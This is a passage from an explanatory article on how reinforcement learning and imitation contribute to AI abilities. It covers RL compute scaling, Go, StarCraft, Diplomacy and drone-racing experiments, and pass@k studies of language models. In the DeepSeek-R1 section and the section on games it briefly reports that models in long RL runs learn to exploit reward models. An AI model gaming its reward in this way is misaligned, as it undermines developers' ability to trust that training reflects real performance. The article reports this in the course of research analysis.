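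Developers have several ways to get the first successes. They can start with shorter tasks. If each step succeeds 10% of the time, a two-step version succeeds 1% of the time, and about 15% of groups of 16 attempts contain a success. They can score each step, if they can check it. Or they can raise the starting success rate by imitation, which Millidge sees as the main purpose of mid-training. Internet text contains few examples of someone working through a long task with software tools, so developers add such examples before RL begins. He thinks this works around the problem of exploration without solving it. Developers are either trying to cover every valuable task with human data or hoping that a model will learn from enough human examples how to explore on its own.

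The same arithmetic makes it hard to tell a new ability from a more reliable old one. If RL raises success on each step from 80% to 95%, success on the whole task rises 31-fold. If RL raises it from 10% to 95%, the ability looks new. The base model would score zero on a pass@k test with any practical number of attempts, even though it already got each step right one time in ten.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows how far such changes in probability can go, using a mathematical model in which a language model picks a strategy from a fixed library and then carries it out. The researchers prove that RL can increase the number of problems solved within a given number of attempts without adding any strategy, by making rare but valid ones more common. RL can also reduce the number of problems solved, by suppressing strategies that other problems need. Because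 the mathematical model assumes a fixed library, the proof leaves open whether RL can also create new strategies.

Even if RL only reweights what the base model could already do, as people sometimes say, this is a weak limit on what it can achieve. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to every sequence of tokens, including a proof that no mathematician has found. Making that proof likely would be both reweighting and a superhuman result. In practice, RL is limited by whether it can find a path of partial successes from the base model to the proof.

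### How much of the ability comes from imitation

Some alignment researchers argue that imitation still supplies most of what language models can do, and they measure its share in "bits of selection". Each doubling of the chance of success counts as one bit. Suppose a question has one correct answer, 20 tokens long. A model choosing at random from 100,000 tokens would produce it with probability $10^{-100}$. If imitation raises that to 0.1% and RL then raises it to 90%, the two contributions are

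$$\log_2\frac{10^{-3}}{10^{-100}} \approx 322 \text{ bits} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \log_2\frac{0.9}{0.001} \approx 10 \text{ bits}$$

The result also holds for longer tasks. In the 20-step example, raising the success rate per step from 10% to 95% is worth about 65 bits. But a 2,000-token solution is more than 33,000 bits away from random choice, so imitation still supplies over 99% of the total.

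This argument rightly challenges the idea that a checkable reward is all a model needs. But most of the 322 bits go into producing sensible language, and a model that writes fluent nonsense already has many of them. A few bits can also matter a great deal. The rule for long division fits in a few lines, but someone who knows only the multiplication tables can't divide large numbers without it. If RL mainly teaches a model when to check its work, start again or give up on an approach, that may take very little information and still improve almost everything the model does.

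Laboratories' high spending on RL is good evidence that more RL is useful, but poor evidence against the claim that RL has contributed little of the existing ability. A laboratory that allocates compute well will shift it between pretraining and RL until the last dollar spent on each buys the same improvement. That can happen even when pretraining has supplied nearly all the ability so far, as long as its cheapest gains have already been made.

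For abilities beyond human level, random text is also the wrong starting point for counting bits of selection. Suppose that the best mathematicians solve a certain kind of problem 1% of the time and that, as before, the base model succeeds 0.1% of the time and the RL-trained model 90%. Imitation supplied 322 of the 332 bits, but the model was still worse than those mathematicians before RL supplied the other 10. A count that starts from random text can't show which kind of training took a model past people, because human level may lie anywhere between random text and the trained model's performance.

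### What more compute buys

The information in each attempt doesn't determine how quickly a model improves, so several researchers have measured the improvement directly. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compared two charts that OpenAI published in 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model. Both show scores on the AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, as compute grows about a hundredfold. In one chart the extra compute goes into RL, and in the other it goes into inference, the computation a model does while answering. Here, more inference mostly means a longer chain of thought.

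A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, each tenfold increase adds about 15 points, so going from 20% to 80% takes four tenfold increases, or 10,000 times the compute. OpenAI's training curve for o1 and its successor o3 fits this estimate, rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

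Ord then made a rougher comparison with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Two earlier estimates equated the gain from such a step with the gain from about 1,000 times as much inference compute, which by Ord's ratio would take a million times as much RL compute. Early RL gains took little compute because developers started with almost no RL. But xAI's launch chart for Grok 4, in July 2025, suggested that its RL compute had already caught up with pretraining. Once the two are equal, using 10 times as much RL compute multiplies total training compute by 5.5. In October 2025, Ord's first version, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, allowed for one more jump in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5 for little extra compute. The November version allowed for "another jump or two".

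RL's low information per attempt can't fully explain this slow improvement. If RL needed 10,000 times more compute than pretraining at every level of ability, its curve would start later but rise just as steeply. Episodes that get longer during training could make the curve flatter. If episode length grows in proportion to the number of episodes completed, 100 times more compute allows only 10 times more episodes.

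*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), from the AI trends research institute Epoch AI, agrees with Ord that when a model can already solve a task with enough inference, more inference is often the cheaper way to improve its score. But Epoch AI considers the 10,000 figure poorly supported. The figure comes from a few points on charts that don't give absolute amounts of compute, and OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while RL was such a small part of the cost. Better algorithms and training tasks have probably made the curve steeper since then.

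Small changes in the slope greatly change Ord's conclusion. If each tenfold increase in RL compute raised scores by twice as many points, RL would match inference, and a GPT-sized step would take 1,000 times more RL compute instead of a million times more. Epoch AI cites a study in which one recipe had more than twice the slope of a standard one, although at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3.

That study is the largest published set of RL scaling experiments on language models of its time. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU hours, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They measured its average pass rate on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

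$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $C$ is the RL compute, $R_0$ the starting pass rate and $A$ the ceiling that the curve approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. The researchers' best recipe, ScaleRL, had a $B$ of about 2 in comparison runs. With that value, a model makes 90% of its total gain by three times $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 99% by ten times. In their longest run, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU hours, and it closely predicted the pass rate up to 100,000.

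The ceiling applies to one model, one set of problems and one training recipe, and changing any of these can move it. In an early version of the recipe, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the predicted ceiling from 52% to 61%. Longer answers also raised it, though they slowed early progress. A larger model, Llama 4 Scout, surpassed the smaller model's results with a sixth of the RL compute. Scout's pretraining was also different, so the comparison can't separate the effects of size and pretraining, but it shows that the result of RL depends heavily on the starting model.

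An S-curve that levels off and Ord's straight line lead to very different forecasts, but a short run isn't enough to distinguish them. Cheng and colleagues fitted both to RL runs on Alibaba's open model Qwen3-14B-Base, then trained with nearly twice as much compute. Both fitted the first part of the runs almost perfectly. After that, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-curve predicted. The predictions held up well for mathematics and less well for programming and planning. They note that Meta reported steady, straight-line gains in the training scores of its 2026 model Muse Spark, but scores on training tasks don't show how far the improvement carries over to other work.

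These curves describe progress on a fixed set of problems. Developers can keep adding harder problems and new kinds of task, and Epoch AI believes that much of their effort since o3 has gone into this. A model can therefore level off on each set of problems while RL keeps teaching it new things, as long as developers can keep finding tasks that can be scored reliably.

### How much compute goes into RL

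In 2016, Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, compared machine intelligence to a cake. Learning by prediction was the cake itself, supervised learning the icing and RL the cherry on top. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* still uses this picture for language models, but adds that for agents, RL's share of the compute may be too large to call it a cherry.

The published figures show a rapid rise from a low base, such as about 5% for DeepSeek's R1. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* still described laboratories' spending on RL as generally small next to pretraining. The Grok 4 chart appeared a month later. By January 2026, Kourabi and Patel's *RL Environments and RL for Science* was reporting that more RL compute was producing major capability gains and that laboratories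 were intent on increasing it further.

Among 2026 models, pretraining still took most of the compute for K2-Horizon, but Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an industry blog post, reports that the coding company Cursor used more compute on RL for its model Composer 1.5 than had gone into pretraining the base model. The post concludes that the same is now true at the leading laboratories, but one company's coding model is weak evidence for that. RL's share of compute has clearly grown from a few percent, and it has probably reached half or more for at least some models.

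Any such share also depends on whether one counts chip hours or calculations. Chips spend much of their time waiting during RL, and Epoch AI, in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumes that they reach 5–20% of their peak speed in RL, against 15–35% in pretraining. At the middle of both ranges, a laboratory that gave half its training chip hours to RL would do only a third of its training calculations in RL. The share also depends on whether one counts only the final training run, which used a minority of research compute at all three companies Epoch AI examined, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest includes experiments, and a laboratory may test RL methods and tasks many times before the run that produces the finished model.

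## Experiments in games

Games offer a more direct test of what imitation learning and RL can achieve than compute figures, which show only how much effort developers put into each kind of training. Researchers can train one program on human games and another by RL, then have them play each other, or play people, under the same rules.

The strongest programs in the games below all used RL, but the games differ in whether RL also needed examples of human play. It didn't need them in Go, but in StarCraft II and Minecraft it needed them to get started, at least with the methods of the time. In Diplomacy, where players have to cooperate, a program that has never seen human play can do very well with copies of itself but poorly with other players.

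### Go, with and without human games

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no program can examine every continuation. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) began with imitation. They trained a neural network on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the human player's move. It predicted correctly in 57.0% of new positions, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier program.

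They then copied this network and improved the copy by RL. It played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, and its only reward was for the result of the game. The improved copy won more than 80% of its games against the imitation network. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, even though Pachi ran 100,000 simulations for each move and the network didn't look ahead. The best previous network trained only by imitation had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

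The full AlphaGo program combined several networks with a tree search, which explores possible continuations before choosing a move. One network proposed moves to explore and another estimated who would win. Although the RL network was stronger at Go, the imitation network worked better for proposing moves. Silver and colleagues suspect this is because people consider a range of promising moves, whereas RL optimizes for the single best one.

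AlphaGo's network for estimating the winner learned better from self-play than from human games. When trained on human games, it memorised the results, with an error of 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. When trained on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, it had an error of about 0.23 on both. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. Because both versions learned from human games and self-play, the matches couldn't show whether the human games were necessary.

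Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, tested this in 2017 by leaving the human games out. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, started with random parameters and played only against itself. Before each move it ran a search of 1,600 simulations, guided by a single network that both proposed moves and estimated the winner. The search usually found better moves than the network did alone, so the researchers trained the network to match the search's choices and to predict the result of the game. The better network then made the next searches stronger. Apart from a small term that limits the size of the parameters, the loss for one position was

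$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

Here $z$ is the result of the game (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and $v$ is the network's prediction of it. For each move $a$, $\pi_a$ is the probability the search produced and $p_a$ is the probability the network produced on its own.

The second term is an imitation loss that trains the network to copy the program's own search instead of a person. It gives the network a target at every move, whereas a language model in RL may get one score for thousands of tokens. This probably explains part of why AlphaGo Zero learned so quickly. After 36 hours of training it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours and 4.9 million games of self-play it beat that version 100–0.

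To compare self-play with imitation, the researchers trained a network of the same design on human games and used it in a similar program with search. This network correctly predicted 54.3% of professional players' moves, against 49.0% for the self-play network. But the self-play program overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours and became much stronger. A program that plays better than professionals has to disagree with them in some positions, so beyond a certain point, improving at Go makes it worse at predicting their moves.

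One weakness of the comparison is that the human games came from amateurs. A network trained on professional games might have played better. The paper is also inconsistent about a second measure, how well each network predicted the winners of professional games. The self-play network has the smaller error in the data tables, 0.177 against 0.207, but the researchers write in the main text that the human-trained network did better.

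A larger version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days and played 29 million games. The researchers compared it with their earlier programs on the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

| Program | Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Imitation, then RL | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Imitation, then RL | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Imitation, then the AlphaGo Zero method | 4,858 |
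| AlphaGo Zero | RL only | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | RL only | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Master is the best parallel to today's language models, because it learned first from human games and then by reinforcement learning. It won 60–0 against the strongest professionals in online games, so starting from imitation didn't hold it at human level. AlphaGo Zero then beat Master 89–11. Master also used hand-designed descriptions of the board, which Zero did not, so this result doesn't prove that the human games did lasting harm.

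Without search, AlphaGo Zero's rating falls by more than 2,000 points, to slightly below that of the program that beat Fan Hui. Much of its superhuman strength therefore comes from computation during the game, although training makes the search so effective.

During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later came to prefer variations that nobody had known. Human beginners learn early about "ladders", which are capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training. Its successor, AlphaZero, also mastered chess and the Japanese game shogi by self-play.

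### StarCraft II and Minecraft

StarCraft II is a video game in which players build an economy and an army while seeing only part of what their opponent is doing. At each step there are about $10^{26}$ possible actions, and a game takes thousands of actions. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes DeepMind's program AlphaStar. DeepMind first trained it to predict the actions in recordings of human games, then trained it with RL for 44 days. They tested versions from three stages of training on the game's official server, using anonymous accounts.

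With imitation alone, AlphaStar ranked above 84% of players. After 27 days of RL it ranked above 99.5%, and the final version ranked above 99.8%. The researchers limited how fast it could act, so it didn't win by clicking faster than a person. The final version meets the "exceptional" standard on the scale of AGI levels, which requires the 99th percentile, but its rank doesn't show that it was better than every player. Each version played only 30 to 60 games with each of the game's three races.

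The researchers also ran smaller experiments, on one map and with one race, to measure how much the human data mattered. On the rating scale they used, a program that never acts scores 0, the game's built-in "Very Easy" opponent scores 418, and its "Elite" opponent scores 603.

| Training | Rating |
|---|---|
| RL without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| RL from an imitation start | 1,020 |
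| The same, with a penalty for moving away from the imitation agent | 1,400 |
| The same, with strategies taken from human games | 1,540 |

RL without human data produced play well below the level of the "Very Easy" opponent. To explain why, Vinyals and colleagues describe a program that has learned to fight with ground units. If it builds aircraft but uses them badly, it loses more often, and it is very unlikely to stumble on the thousands of correct steps needed to use them well. This is the exploration problem from the 20-step calculation, with far more steps.

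Starting RL from the imitation-trained program added only 84 points over imitation alone. Most of the gain came when the researchers also penalized the program for departing from human play throughout RL. Without the penalty, the program presumably stopped using strategies that weren't yet winning and so never learned to use them well. These runs were short by AlphaStar's standards, so they can't show that RL without human data would still have failed with longer training.

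Self-play has another difficulty in StarCraft II. Strategy A may beat B, and B may beat C, while C beats A, so a program that trains only against its latest version can keep cycling through the same strategies. The researchers therefore trained the main programs against a "league" of opponents, which included old versions of them and other programs designed only to find their weaknesses. The league grew to almost 900 different players.

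Huge numbers of videos show people playing Minecraft, an open-world game in which players gather materials and build things, but the videos don't show which keys the players pressed. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI collected a small set of recordings that included key presses and mouse movements, and used it to train a model to infer the actions from the images. They ran this model on a large collection of online videos, then used the inferred actions to train a second model to imitate the players. The second model chose mouse and keyboard actions 20 times a second.

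The imitation model could already do some things in the game. With further imitation and RL, it learned tasks that Baker and colleagues call "impossible to learn from scratch" by RL. Language models are trained in a similar order, with imitation before RL. "Impossible" is best read as a claim about the RL methods of 2022, because better exploration can remove the need for human examples.

In Diplomacy, a player often has more than $10^{20}$ legal combinations of orders in a single turn, and earlier programs had relied on human games to find the sensible ones. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced DORA, a program that learned without human games. DORA started from the orders its network proposed, changed those of a few neighbouring units at a time, and added the best variation it found to its list of options if that variation improved the result. Completely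 random orders were much less useful. In one position, the chance of randomly choosing either of the two actions that would save a player was about one in a million.

### Why cooperation needs human data

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. They write their orders secretly and reveal them at the same time. An attack often succeeds only if one player's unit supports another's, so players have to form alliances, even though only one can win outright. The experiments here mostly used the "no-press" version, in which players can't send messages and have to show their intentions through their moves.

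Bakhtin and colleagues first tested DORA on a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. It played 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it beforehand as much as they liked. DORA scored 87%, or 78% after a statistical correction for luck. It won all 13 games as Austria, the easier side. However, a program trained only to exploit DORA's weaknesses beat it about 90% of the time. DORA was therefore superhuman relative to the people it played, but far from perfect.

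In the seven-player game, the researchers tested one program against six copies of SearchBot, an earlier program that looked ahead using networks trained on human games. If all seven played equally well, each would score 14.3%.

| Program playing against six SearchBots | Average score |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.1% |
| Imitation with search during play | 13.9% |
| DORA (RL without human data, with search) | 11.0% |
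| RL from an imitation start, with search | 36.3% |

One DORA among six SearchBots did slightly worse than average, while one SearchBot among six DORAs scored only 1.1%. Even two versions of DORA that differed only in their random starting conditions couldn't play well together. One scored 7.5% among six copies of the other, and the other scored 3.2% with the roles reversed. DORA had learned to play very well, but only with partners that played the same way.

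The difference between the two-player and seven-player results comes from game theory. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, each player has a strategy that guarantees a certain result whatever the opponent does. If $u(\pi,\sigma)$ is the average score of strategy $\pi$ against strategy $\sigma$, the guaranteed result is

$$v = \max_{\pi}\,\min_{\sigma}\, u(\pi,\sigma)$$

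In a balanced game, a player who uses this strategy won't lose on average. Suitable self-play methods approach it, so a program doesn't need to know how people play. If a human opponent does something unexpected, the program's average result will stay the same or improve.

Self-play is not guaranteed to produce a program that cooperates well with people. Suppose two allies can attack a province in the north or one in the south, and the attack succeeds only if both choose the same one. "Always north" and "always south" work equally well, so self-play may settle on either. If people choose north 90% of the time, a program that settled on south will succeed with a human ally 10% of the time. With five such independent choices, a program that settled each one at random has a 1 in 32 chance of matching the usual human choice on all of them. More self-play doesn't help, because the program already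 cooperates perfectly with its training partner.

In *No-Press Diplomacy*'s successor study, the same group gives language as the clearest example. A program that learned to communicate only with copies of itself would almost certainly not end up speaking English. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, therefore kept their new program, Diplodocus, close to human play throughout. They first trained an imitation model on human games. During planning and RL, each player $i$ in the program's simulations then maximised

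$$\tilde{u}_i = u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

In this formula, $u_i$ is the player's expected score given everyone's strategy, and $\tau_i$ is the imitation model. The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the player's choices depart from that model's, and $\lambda$ sets how much this costs. After many rounds of planning, the probability of each action $a$ approaches

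$$\pi_i(a) \propto \tau_i(a)\,\exp\!\big(Q(a)/\lambda\big)$$

where $Q(a)$ is the action's estimated value. Suppose people choose action A 90% of the time and B 10%, but B is worth 0.1 more. With a very large $\lambda$, the program copies people and chooses B 10% of the time. At $\lambda = 0.1$ it chooses B 23% of the time, and at $\lambda = 0.01$ almost always.

Diplodocus used different values of $\lambda$ for itself and for the other players. It modeled the others as staying fairly close to human habits, then chose its own actions with a low $\lambda$ so that it could play better moves while still predicting what its partners were likely to do. AlphaStar had a similar penalty, but Bakhtin and colleagues point out that such penalties had mostly helped exploration. In Diplomacy, the penalty also helps the program identify which of many possible ways of cooperating people actually use.

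Diplodocus competed in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, all anonymous. Two versions of Diplodocus had the highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games, and they ranked first and third by Elo rating. This is strong play against a mixed group of people, but weaker evidence of how Diplodocus would do against the best players. Later in 2022, Meta's Cicero extended the approach to the full game of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate in writing, and did well against people in an online league.

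Models learned the conventions by imitation, but imitation alone was not enough for strong play. Bakhtin and colleagues note that imitation models in chess, Go and Diplomacy often play worse than the people they learned from. Two of the small chess models were exceptions, but only when sampled at low temperature.

### A race in the physical world

Drone racing shows that RL without human examples can also beat an expert in the physical world. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) at the University of Zurich, working with Google DeepMind, trained a drone-racing program in simulation. It raced against earlier versions of itself and a fixed group of other opponents, in a league like AlphaStar's. Training took about 27 hours on one graphics card. The program then flew real drones, without further training, against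 Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss national champion.

The course had seven gates and a race lasted three laps. The program's best time flying alone was 16.07 seconds and Schaepper's was 17.11, a difference of 6%. Both completed every solo run. In five one-on-one races, the program finished every time, while Schaepper completed on average 53% of the distance before crashing. In four races against three drones, he completed 58% on average and the drones 92%. He was usually behind and took greater risks to catch up.

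The program flew only a few races, all against one person, and the two sides had different information. Schaepper flew using the video from his drone's camera, while a motion-capture system gave the program the position and speed of every drone. Jack Clark adds in *Import AI 460*, an AI newsletter, that the program ran on a separate computer, not on the drones. No version of the program was trained by imitation, so the experiment can't show what human flying data would have added.

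The researchers made the task easier at first to help exploration. Early in training, the gates were twice their normal size, and the other drones were invisible and couldn't collide with the learner. Human knowledge therefore still shaped the training, through the order of the exercises rather than examples of flying.

The problem of unfamiliar partners also appeared in drone racing. In simulation, four programs that had trained together learned to avoid one another almost perfectly by taking different routes. But when each one raced against copies of itself, it completed only about 60% of the race on average. League training, which uses a wider range of opponents, reduced this problem. Averaged over races with one to eight drones, the league-trained program crashed 23% of the time, compared with 78% for programs that had learned to fly alone. The wider training slowed it by only 0.03 seconds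 per lap.

### Where other tasks differ from games

AlphaGo Zero had no human games to learn from, but it had the exact rules. It could list every legal move, work out the position each one would produce, and score a finished game without error. This made its search possible, and its network improved by training on the search results. A program that runs a business or designs a drug can't calculate the consequences of its actions in this way. The drone result suggests that the simulation does not always have to be exact. Geles and colleagues call their model of the air currents between drones a very coarse approximation, yet what the program learned still worked on real drones. But drones are easier to simulate than patients or markets, because engineers understand their physics well.

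Simulation also makes practice fast. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, or about 19 per second. If each game had instead been a ten-minute conversation with a person, the conversations would have taken 93 years one after another. A company with millions of users could hold many conversations at once, but it would still have to wait for people to respond. The speed at which RL passed human level in Go is therefore weak evidence of how quickly it could do so in tasks where each attempt needs a person or a laboratory.

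The rules of a game determine who wins, so a surprising move in Go can be judged by whether it leads to a win. When a reward model evaluates business plans, a surprising idea may score well only because the reward model is flawed.

Another advantage of self-play is that the opponent improves along with the program, whereas a fixed set of mathematics problems doesn't get harder as the model gets better. The program therefore keeps winning roughly half its games, the rate at which a win-or-lose result carries the most information.

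Two-player competition is a special case. Many useful tasks involve people whose habits and language a program can't deduce from the rules, as in seven-player Diplomacy. A program can learn these from records of human behavior or by interacting with people, but not by playing against itself. For such tasks, AlphaGo Zero's success without human data is a poor guide to whether a language model could succeed without pretraining.

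## Experiments on language models

RL could replace human examples altogether in Go, but RL for language models starts with a model already trained on human text. Researchers disagree about whether it gives that model new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. They have tested this mostly on mathematics problems, because a program can check the answers.

### Reinforcement learning straight from a base model

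Developers usually fine-tune a model on worked solutions before they start RL. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a model, R1-Zero, that was trained without this step. The researchers suspected that human ways of reasoning would narrow the model's exploration, so they applied RL directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters.

The researchers prompted the model to write out its reasoning and then its answer, each between markers, but gave no advice on how to reason. A program scored each attempt on whether the final answer was correct, or the code passed its tests, and on whether the attempt used the markers, giving the two scores equal weight. The researchers avoided reward models at this stage because language models tend to learn to exploit them in long RL runs. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, and training lasted 10,400 steps,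 or about 5.3 million attempts.

On the 2024 AIME competition, R1-Zero's success rate on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, well above the average human competitor. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each question raised the rate to 86.7%. As training went on, R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer, and it more often checked its work or tried another approach. At one point, its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. But R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was weak at writing and open-ended questions, so DeepSeek brought imitation back for the finished R1.

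R1-Zero shows that RL can turn a base model into a strong mathematical reasoner without a separate stage of imitating solutions. It doesn't show that the reasoning was new to the model, which had already been trained on an enormous amount of text. The base model's score of 15.6% on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 could have arisen in two ways. If the model always solved about five problems and never solved the rest, RL taught it to solve about 18 new ones. If it solved every problem about one time in six, it already had a 93% chance of solving any given problem at least once in 16 attempts, and RL only made it more reliable.

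### What pass@k can show

To separate these situations, researchers give the model many attempts at each problem before and after RL. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that succeeds 1% of the time will solve the problem at least once in 256 attempts with a probability of 92%. At 0.1% the figure is 23%. In practice, researchers make $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate how likely a random selection of $k$ attempts is to include a correct one:

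$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

They then average this over all the problems in a test.

Suppose a base model can solve 80 of 100 problems but succeeds on each of those 80 only 2% of the time. After RL, it solves 60 of the 100 problems 70% of the time and never solves the other 40.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 42% |
| 16 | 22% | 60% |
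| 64 | 58% | 60% |
| 256 | 80% | 60% |

The RL-trained model does far better with one attempt, but the base model overtakes it somewhere between 64 and 256 attempts. This crossing means the base model could already solve a wider range of problems, and RL made it solve some of them reliably but others less often. If RL had taught the model to solve new problems without losing old ones, the RL-trained model would also stay ahead with many attempts.

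Lucky guesses can distort the comparison. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 256 attempts 23% of the time, and within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. This probably favours base models, whose answers vary more.

The number of attempts is also limited. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a problem with no success in 256 attempts could still have a success rate of up to 1.16%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, about one in six groups of 16 attempts would contain a success, enough for RL to begin learning from it. A problem that appears out of reach may therefore be one the model solves rarely, and when RL appears to have removed the ability to solve a problem, the success rate may have dropped from 2% to 0.1%. Any language model would eventually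 solve everything with unlimited attempts, so a crossing is informative only at a number of attempts that is practical to run.

Whether a high pass@256 is useful depends on the task. If a program can check each attempt, as with a formal proof, a model that succeeds 1% of the time already has a usable ability. Someone who wants medical advice and can't tell which of 256 answers is right gets very little from such a model.

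### The case that RL brings out existing ability

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared pass@k before and after RL across several families of open models. For mathematics, they mainly used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Another group had trained versions of these models with RL on two standard sets of mathematics problems.

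The RL-trained models scored higher at small $k$ on every mathematics benchmark, but the base models overtook them once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Even RL-trained models chosen for their strength on AIME started nearly 30 points ahead but fell behind as $k$ increased.

To rule out guessing, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were five of six and four of six. So guessing can't account for most of the result on GSM8K, but the AIME check covers too few problems to show much about harder problems.

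The pattern also appeared in questions about images and in programming, where a guess will almost never pass a full set of tests. But these comparisons started from fine-tuned models instead of base models. One of the programming models had been distilled from DeepSeek's R1, so it already had some of the benefit of RL.

Yue and colleagues also measured how likely the base models were to generate the RL-trained models' solutions, and concluded that the base models could already produce them. Six RL algorithms gave similar results. All left a large gap between the trained model's success on one attempt and the base model's success within 256 attempts, so they made only part of the base model's existing ability reliable. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, extended the range of problems a model could solve. The researchers present these findings as a limit of current RL methods,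 and suggest that more training, better exploration and tasks with many rounds of interaction might overcome it.

If RL mostly makes a model's likelier answers more likely still, it should be possible to get much of the benefit without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this by changing how they drew answers from a base model. They aimed to choose each complete answer $y$ with a probability proportional to

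$$p(y)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha > 1$$

where $p(y)$ is the probability that the base model gives it. This differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose one opening step leads to a single solution with probability 0.4, and another leads to three solutions with probability 0.2 each. With $\alpha = 2$, the weights are $0.4^2 = 0.16$ for the first opening and $3 \times 0.2^2 = 0.12$ for the second, so the first is more likely. The matching temperature of 0.5 compares $0.4^2$ with $0.6^2$ and favours the second, even though each solution it leads to is less likely.

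Nobody can calculate the probability of every possible answer, so Karan and Du used an approximation. The model writes part of an answer, then the algorithm has it rewrite everything after a random point. The algorithm chooses randomly between the old and new versions, with odds based mainly on how probable each is. After several rounds, the model moves on to the next part. The algorithm has no access to correct answers.

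Karan and Du tested this method on Qwen2.5-7B, a version of that model specialized for mathematics, and Microsoft's smaller Phi-3.5-mini. It nearly matched models trained with RL on mathematics when solving mathematics problems, and did better than them on some other tasks, including programming. Its attempts also varied more. Karan and Du cite Shao and colleagues (2025), who improved models by training them with random rewards. A random reward carries no information about mathematics, so any improvement must come from something the model already had.

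This is good evidence that at 7 billion parameters, much of what a modest amount of RL achieves was already available in the base model. But the method works only if correct solutions tend to be more probable than wrong ones. Like the vote among chess players, it makes common mistakes more common. RL rewards the outcome, so it can also favour a solution to which the base model gives a low probability, as long as the model generates it at least occasionally.

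### Why the range of solvable problems can shrink

A shrinking range needs an explanation, because nothing in the reward tells a model to forget. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, traced it to the way that training on one problem affects others. After a small training step on problem $x$ and attempt $y$, the probability of a solution $y'$ to another problem $x'$ changes by approximately

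$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y'\mid x') \approx \eta\, A(x,y)\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\cdot\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y'\mid x')$$

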